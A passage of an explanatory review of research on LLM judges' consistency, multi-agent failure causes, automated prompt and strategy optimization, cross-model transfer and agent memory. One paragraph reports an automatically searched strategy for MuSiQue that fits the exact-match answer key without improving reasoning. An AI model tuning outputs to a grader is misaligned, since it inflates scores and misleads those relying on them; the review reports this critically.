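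*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of rewording prompts more directly, by giving 880 items to 25 judges, none from OpenAI, and subtracting each judge's inconsistency on identical prompts. Rewording lowered the rate of identical verdicts by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, but by only 3.4 to 5.7 points on three tasks with two possible answers. Reducing the five ratings to high and low shrank the 18.1-point drop to 7.4, so much of the instability came from the five-point scale.

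*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found larger changes on two-way choices. A second prompt reversed the majority verdict on 2 of 10 questions for one judge and 3 of 10 for another, though the sample is very small and the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions. On the whole, a pipeline should get steadier checks by asking for a yes or no rather than a score. But steady verdicts can be wrong. As Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, a judge that makes the same mistakes under both wordings gets a perfect stability score, and so would a checker that contained the discount rule.

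### Voting over several wordings

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* addresses this by prompting the judge with all five wordings and accepting a verdict that more than half of them produce. On three datasets with human grades, the original prompt's verdicts correlated with the human grades at 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49, while the majority verdicts correlated at 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55.

Part of this gain probably comes from leaving out hard cases. On rating scales, only 58.7% of cases produced a majority. When the researchers used the average of the five scores for the cases without a majority, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, still above those for a single prompt. They did not test five runs of one wording, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from varying the words and how much from asking more than once. All five votes also came from the same model, so voting would not remove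 errors that the model makes under every wording.

Asking five times takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a small classifier to predict when the first verdict would match the majority and the judge could skip the other four calls. They estimate that this reduces the average from five calls to about two. But the classifier recognizes 69% of stable cases, and their calculation treats this as 69% of all cases. On rating scales, where fewer than half of the cases are stable, the error rates they report imply an average of about three calls.

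Choosing better words at the start would be cheaper, but the researchers found no wording that reliably helped. They compared 50 judge prompts on six features:

- how the prompt describes the judge's role
- whether it gives a command or a description of the task
- how it lays out the criteria
- how strict it is about the format of the answer
- how much context it provides
- how formal its vocabulary is

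None of the six features consistently raised agreement between different models. Most of the apparent benefit of strict format instructions disappeared when the researchers accounted for the other features.

### How many failures begin with the instructions

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known breakdown of failures in systems that combine several model calls. Experts read 150 records of runs and developed a list of 14 types of failure. A language model then used the list to label 1,642 records from seven systems.

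"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" classes 44.2% of the failures as "system design issues", a category that covers faults in how developers specified the task and roles. That figure is not the share caused by bad prompts, because it includes 15.7 points for repeating finished steps and 12.4 for failing to notice that the task was complete. Another 11.8 points are for disobeying the task specification, where the instruction itself may have been good.

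The labels are also uncertain, because a model assigned most of them. When *MAESTRO* gave several judge models the same outputs and the same definitions of failure, the models disagreed about the causes of the failures.

Cemri and colleagues also rewrote the prompts of two systems: AG2, which solved math problems, and ChatDev, which wrote software. Their results give a more practical measure of how much the instructions mattered. The last column shows the share of the original failures that the new prompts removed.

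| System and test | Original prompts | Better prompts | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, math | 84.75% | 89.75% | 33% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, math | 84.25% | 89.0% | 30% |
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 13% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 7% |

The gains are three extra successes on the 32 programs and about one on HumanEval, so chance could explain both. The mathematics results are more convincing, but about two thirds of the failures in mathematics remained. These systems used models from the time of GPT-4o, and current models may fail in other ways.

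### Mistakes by the coordinating model

In some systems, a coordinating model decides which step to run next, so its errors affect every later step. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, the coordinator was Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that assigned work to helper models that searched the web, wrote code or read files.

Letting the coordinator reason before acting usually helped a lot. It raised accuracy from 12.7% to 23.0% on GAIA, a set of tasks that require tools, and from 20% to 55% on 60 AIME problems. When only the helpers reasoned, these scores rose to just 15.8% and 25%. Once the coordinator reasoned, the size of the helpers hardly mattered. The system scored 23.0% on GAIA with 1.7-billion-parameter helpers and 23.6% with 32-billion-parameter ones.

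The researchers also describe cases where reasoning misled the coordinator. In some, it skipped the code tool or never tried a search. In another, it had a strong belief about part of the question and wrote a search query to confirm it. Without reasoning, it sent a neutral query and found the answer with one search. The researchers give only single examples and don't count how often these failures occurred, but the overall scores show that reasoning prevented many more failures than it caused.

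Errors introduced by a helper also spread. In one case, a search returned the wrong identifier, and the coding helper used it to compute a wrong result, much as the solving step computed $26 from a bad plan. The coding helper had little chance of noticing, because each helper in this system receives its own standing prompt and a short description of its task, and can't compare the coordinator's request with what the user wanted.

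## Strategies written by models instead of people

A person who writes a strategy prompt usually tries a few versions and keeps one that seems to work. A program can try hundreds, scoring each on sample problems with the same model that will later use it. This automated search is called *prompt optimization*, and it could remove some of the defects of human prompts. An expert's habits matter less when prompts are selected only by score, and a rule written for an older model should be removed once it stops helping. But a prompt selected for its score on one set of problems may be even narrower than one written by a person with the whole task in mind.

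### Generate, test and revise

StrategyLLM, a 2023 system, shows the basic method. A model proposes several strategies for a type of problem, then tests each one on sample problems with known answers. It keeps the strategies that reach a set accuracy, and revises and retests the others.

When strategies are tested on only a few problems, a poor one can pass by luck. Suppose a strategy must solve 8 problems out of 10 to pass. One that works half the time will pass about 5.5% of the time. If the model proposes 20 such strategies, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.945²⁰, or about 68%. Revising and retesting the failures raises that chance further.

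In *Strategist*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran StrategyLLM with GPT-6 writing the strategies and small Qwen3 models carrying them out. StrategyLLM averaged 67.3% on ten benchmarks, and four newer systems of the same kind averaged between 64.2% and 67.0%. Human-designed methods did much better, averaging 78.2%. For each benchmark, the researchers had used a sample of training questions to pick the best of 18 such methods, which included self-consistency and Tree of Thoughts.

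According to Lu and colleagues, many of the automatic strategies fitted the few questions used to develop them but failed on the test. Two benchmarks account for about two thirds of the gap between StrategyLLM and the human-designed method. On BIG-Bench Hard, StrategyLLM scored 35.5% and the human-designed method scored 86.0%. All five automatic systems scored below 40% on that benchmark, perhaps because a few sample questions can't represent 23 tasks with different answer formats.

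### Rewriting a prompt after reading its failures

A score shows that a prompt failed but not why. GEPA, an optimizer from 2025, also uses written records of the failures. It works in a loop:

1. It runs the current prompt on some problems and records the model's output and what was wrong with it.
2. A second model reads these records and rewrites the prompt.
3. GEPA tests the new prompt and keeps it if it is the best so far on some of the problems, even if its average is lower.

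The third step keeps prompts that solve problems the others miss. If one prompt solves problems 1 to 6 and another solves only 7 and 8, choosing by average score would discard the second. GEPA keeps both as starting points for later versions.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared GEPA and five other optimizers with a human-written prompt, a single sentence telling the model to find the best move. The optimizers used 559 chess puzzles for training, and the test used another 559. When a model chose a legal but wrong move, the feedback to GEPA included advice to "reassess forcing checks, captures, threats, and replies". The table shows the share of test puzzles solved, averaged over three runs.

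| Model | Human sentence | GEPA | Best optimizer | Worst optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% | 16.3% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 27.0% | 33.9% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 31.5% | 31.5% | 23.2% |
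| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9% | 32.2% | 32.7% | 28.9% |

GEPA beat the human-written sentence for six of the eight models, but by at most 2 percentage points, or about 11 puzzles. Lesort and colleagues found statistically significant gains for four models with at least one optimizer. Their tests compare repeated runs on the same puzzles, so they don't show whether the smaller gains would hold on other puzzles.

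The SIMBA optimizer produced the largest gain, 7.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. It compares successful and failed attempts, then adds rules or worked examples to the prompt. Its prompts for Flash Lite were short, and examples made up about 78% of their text. But an optimizer that only added solved puzzles lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 8.5 points. Luna writes long answers and Flash Lite very short ones, so this fits the earlier finding that worked examples can hurt models that reason at length.

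### Searching over whole procedures

In Strategist, Lu and colleagues' own system, each strategy is a short program that determines which model to call, in what order and with what prompts. GPT-6 writes five candidates in each of ten rounds, drawing on a library of earlier programs. It can read the full record of each candidate's attempts at the training questions. Results on two other sets of questions determine the winner, and GPT-6 doesn't see the individual results on those sets.

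The researchers report that strategies found by the search beat the best human-designed method on 24 of 30 benchmarks. A strategy wins if it raises accuracy by more than 2 points without raising cost by more than 2%, or cuts cost by more than 2% without losing more than 2 points of accuracy. Average accuracy hardly differed, at 74.7% compared with 74.0%, but cost fell by 39% on average. Only seven of the 24 winners passed the accuracy threshold. On GSM8K, the winning strategy scored 92.0%, 2 points below the human-designed method, at 13% of its cost. Some of the other winners were cheaper human-designed methods that the search had found.

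An automatic search for strategies can adapt to how a test is scored as well as to the task, as one strategy discovered for MuSiQue shows. MuSiQue's questions require facts from several passages, and an answer must match the answer key exactly. A model might answer a counting question with a digit when the passage spelled the number as a word, so GPT-6 added a step that writes out the number if that word appears in the passage. The step makes a correct answer more likely to match the key, but it doesn't improve the reasoning.

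Selection also exaggerated the gains. The chosen strategies led the human-designed methods by 4.3 points on the questions used to choose them, but by only 0.7 on new questions. Lu and colleagues use the new questions for all their main results, so the 74.7% average is not inflated in this way. A developer without a separate test set would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

### Equal terms for human prompts

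Neither study compared automatic search with a person who had the same chance to revise. The table shows what each side had to work with.

| Study | Human side | Automatic side |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | One sentence, with no revision | Six optimizers, three runs each for most models, using 559 training puzzles |
| Strategist | The best of 18 methods in six model settings, chosen on up to 100 questions | About 60 candidates, with roughly 20,000 trial runs for a typical benchmark |

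Lesort and colleagues deliberately chose a minimal prompt as a common starting point for every optimizer. They don't claim that the optimized prompts would beat the best manual ones. The gains they report therefore measure how much tuning improves on the untuned prompt. A person who read the same failed puzzles and rewrote the prompt several times might have improved it as much.

The Strategist comparison is fairer. Trying 18 methods in six settings on 100 questions takes 10,800 runs, about half as many as the search. But those runs were used only to select a method, and nobody revised its prompts for the task. The human-designed methods also had to use one model setting throughout, while Strategist could send easy steps to a smaller model, which accounts for part of the saving.

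In both studies, the model writing the strategies was much stronger than most of the models using them. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which wrote new instructions in the chess study, solved 55.4% of the test puzzles itself. In the other study, GPT-6 wrote strategies for Qwen3 models with at most 4 billion parameters. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the stronger model passing on knowledge that a human expert could also have supplied.

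Automatic search clearly saves labour. The chess study's 141 optimization runs and 24 baseline evaluations cost about $800 in total, or roughly $5 each, which is usually less than an hour of an expert's time would cost. A search for a whole procedure needs heavier use to recover its cost. If each trial run cost as much as answering one question with the human-designed method, a 39% saving would recover the cost of 20,000 runs after about 51,000 questions, not counting the cost of GPT-6.

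### Moving a strategy to another model

Because an optimizer tests its prompts on one model, the advice it produces could easily suit only that model. Lu and colleagues tested this by running ten of the strategies found with Qwen3, unchanged, on OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The strategies did better on seven benchmarks with GPT-5 and on eight with Gemini, though on two of those eight the only gain was lower cost. The table shows accuracy on six of the ten.

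| Benchmark | GPT-5, human-designed | GPT-5, discovered | Gemini, human-designed | Gemini, discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 31.0% | 89.5% | 71.0% | 90.5% |
| 2WikiMQA (linked facts) | 29.5% | 78.5% | 21.5% | 77.5% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 84.0% | 95.5% | 85.0% | 93.0% |
| SQuAD v2 (reading) | 57.5% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 70.5% |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 93.0% | 95.0% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
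| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 93.5% | 94.0% | 91.5% | 92.0% |

Some of these margins are too large to reflect better reasoning. A human-designed method scored 86.5% on AQuA-RAT with the small Qwen3 models, so weak reasoning cannot explain GPT-5's 31.0%. Lu and colleagues report that two of the human-designed workflows, self-refinement and debate between several agents, returned malformed answers on GPT-5. They apparently chose the rival methods by their results on Qwen3 and did not repair them for the new models. On 2WikiMQA, the human-designed method scored even lower with Gemini than with GPT-5, which suggests a similar failure may have occurred there.

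With GPT-5, the discovered strategies lost on three benchmarks, where accuracy was within 2 points and the discovered strategy cost more. It is valuable that the strategies keep producing usable answers on new models, but this is weak evidence that they produce better reasoning than a working human-designed method. They also did not always do better with a stronger model. The SQuAD v2 strategy scored 79.1% with Qwen3, higher than with GPT-5 or Gemini.

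Lesort and colleagues tested transfer between models more directly, by giving prompts optimized for seven of their chess models to the others. Of the 49 transfers, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two changed nothing. Seven of the 31 gains came from the prompt optimized for Jev, one of the weakest models, which helped every other model. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy to 17.6%, above the best score from optimizing on DeepSeek itself. The other six prompts helped 24 times and hurt 16 times, a split that chance could easily produce.

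Flash Lite's prompt brought the largest gain of any prompt on its own model, but it lowered accuracy for five of the seven other models. Lesort and colleagues picked each prompt by its best score on the test puzzles and then measured transfer on the same puzzles, so even these results may slightly overstate how well the prompts transfer.

In an earlier test, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found that transferring prompts between models lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4%. They used GEPA to optimize a prompt for each of 11 older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, then gave every prompt to every other model. The task was to judge whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When one model's prompt helped a second model, the second model's prompt didn't necessarily help the first.

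With another model's prompt, the models gave the same answer as before to 90.4% of the 400 questions, so most of the optimized text made no difference to the outcome. Advice may be more likely to transfer in chess, because the human-written sentence contained no guidance about how to look for a move.

### Moving to harder problems and to actual play

An optimized prompt can also fail when the model stays the same but the problems get harder. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) asked models to work out regular expressions, which are formulas that describe sets of strings. For example, the expression a(b|c)\* matches an "a" followed by any sequence of "b"s and "c"s, including an empty one. The star means repetition, and expressions become harder as repetitions are nested.

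A strategy written by GEPA helped somewhat on the easier expressions, but its benefit on the hard ones was less clear. Liu and colleagues suggest that it was mildly overfitted to simple structures. The strategy may also have been sound but too hard for the model to carry out on complicated expressions. A plain description of the required answer format mattered more than the strategy.

Feedback on the model's current attempt helped most where problems were hardest. When the model proposed a wrong expression, a checking program returned strings that the expression misclassified, and the model tried again. On the hardest group of simple expressions, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded in 3.2% of attempts when it learned from random examples, and in 38.1% when it used these counterexamples and could reflect on and repair its answer. This result isn't a direct comparison with GEPA, but counterexamples have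 an advantage over a general strategy because they apply to the particular mistake the model has just made.

The gains in the chess study also came mainly from easier puzzles. Nearly all were on puzzles rated below 2,200, in a set that went up to 2,800. On longer puzzles, the models got more individual moves right but rarely found the full solution.

To see whether better puzzle solving led to better play, Lesort and colleagues had three models play against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, from ten starting positions. The models made at most ten moves from each position instead of playing full games. Stockfish also measured how much worse each move was than the best one available, in hundredths of a pawn.

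The average loss per move fell slightly for all three models (from 56.0 to 52.7 for Flash Lite, for example), but none of the changes was statistically significant. DeepSeek was checkmated in six of 30 games, down from nine, and Qwen in nine, down from 14. Those drops are encouraging but small enough to be chance. A puzzle always has a winning idea to find, whereas the best move in an ordinary position is often a quiet one, so advice to look for checks and captures first is less useful in ordinary positions.

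Strategist's results on new tasks were better. For ten benchmarks not used in the search, GPT-6 took five earlier winning programs, wrote new prompts for them and tested each on up to 300 questions. The chosen programs averaged 81.4%, compared with 77.8% for the human-designed methods. Two reading tests, BoolQ and DROP, accounted for almost two thirds of the total gain, and the BoolQ strategy cost 32 times as much as the human-designed method it was compared with. The method also needed sample questions from the new task, so the results show that a procedure can be worth trying again with new prompts, not that it works everywhere unchanged.

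### How well models put a strategy into words

Optimizers judge a strategy by its results. *StrategyBench* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the more basic ability to state the general rule behind a few solved problems. Qwen3-8B wrote a strategy from three examples, and the smaller Qwen3-4B received that strategy in place of the examples. The paper compared this with giving Qwen3-4B the examples, and ran both conditions with and without a request to reason step by step.

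| Type of task | Examples | Strategy | Examples, step by step | Strategy, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 34.3% | 15.9% | 57.3% | 69.6% |
| Logic | 11.2% | 38.6% | 43.1% | 55.3% |
| Language | 4.4% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 36.1% |
| Spatial | 0.7% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 8.6% |
| Procedural | 0.8% | 1.0% | 19.9% | 26.0% |
| Finding a pattern | 0.6% | 17.0% | 29.0% | 40.9% |

Without step-by-step reasoning, the strategy cut accuracy on numerical tasks by more than half. A rule for a calculation is of little use to a model that has to answer before doing the calculation. When the model could work through the steps, the strategy beat the examples on every type of task, by 4 to 17 points. Some of the baselines are suspiciously low, since three examples should be enough to get more than 1% of pattern problems right. The examples may not have made the answer format clear, in which case the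 strategies helped partly by clarifying it.

The best-written strategies were not the most useful. Qwen3-14B wrote the most concise strategies and followed the required format most often, but its strategies worked no better than those of the 8B model. Training the 8B model on good strategies made its writing more concise and consistent, but the answers became slightly less accurate. Showing the model 30 examples instead of three made the strategies more repetitive but raised accuracy from 20.9% to 25.5%. Authors who edit a strategy to read better may therefore not make it more useful.

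A larger model did not always use a strategy better either. Given the same strategies, written by the 8B model, Qwen3-4B got 20.9% of answers right and Qwen3-8B got 17.7%. A strategy's usefulness depended on the model applying it, as with the mathematics hints, which a retrieval system chose by how well they had worked for a particular model. These results come only from small Qwen3 models. Tan and colleagues could not distinguish bad strategies from good ones that the second model failed to apply, and only 22% of the 8B model's strategies fully met the format their software expected.

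### Rules that agents draw from their own history

An agent can write guidance for itself by summarizing what worked on earlier tasks. A mistaken summary affects what the agent does next, and therefore the evidence for later summaries. Suppose an agent finds one mug in a cabinet and stores the rule "Mugs are in cabinets." On later tasks it searches every cabinet before finding a mug somewhere else, so the records of these successful tasks contain a lot of cabinet searching. If the agent summarizes them, it may write the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original.

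Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. To limit it, they had an agent keep only the records of its tasks. When a new task arrived, the agent could write guidance from the most relevant records, use it once and throw it away. Whether it wrote guidance, and what kind, depended on a selection rule based on results from similar tasks.

They tested this with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text game based on school science. After ten rounds of practice, the average success rates over the nine combinations were:

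| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory (ReAct) | 40.6% |
| Stored rules | 49.0% |
| Stored rules and records | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

On average, agents did better with stored rules than with no memory, but better still with the records alone. Adding rules to the records lowered success in seven of the nine combinations. In some cases, rules lowered success sharply. ExpeL, an earlier method that stores general lessons from past tasks, cut Llama 4 Scout's success on ALFWorld from 29.3% to 7.2%.

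A more controlled test changed only what happened to the guidance after use. When the agent stored it for later tasks instead of discarding it, Llama's success rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the stronger of the two models tested, success fell by 3.3 and 6.7 points, respectively. These results are good evidence that stored guidance can hurt performance, but weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because old rules could also do harm when applied to tasks they don't fit. Wang and colleagues found that flawed rules tended to follow earlier flawed rules, but this association doesn't show that the earlier rules produced the later ones.

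Strategist also keeps a library of what it has learned, including written notes on when each program works, and this seems to help. Without the library, average accuracy on ten benchmarks fell from 78.7% to 65.4%. That drop somewhat overstates the library's benefit, because the full system returns to the human-designed method when no new strategy beats it, and the version without a library did not have this fallback. Storage probably helped here because Strategist tests a stored program on questions from the new task before relying on it. The agents in the memory experiments did not test their rules first, so they used bad ones in the next attempt.
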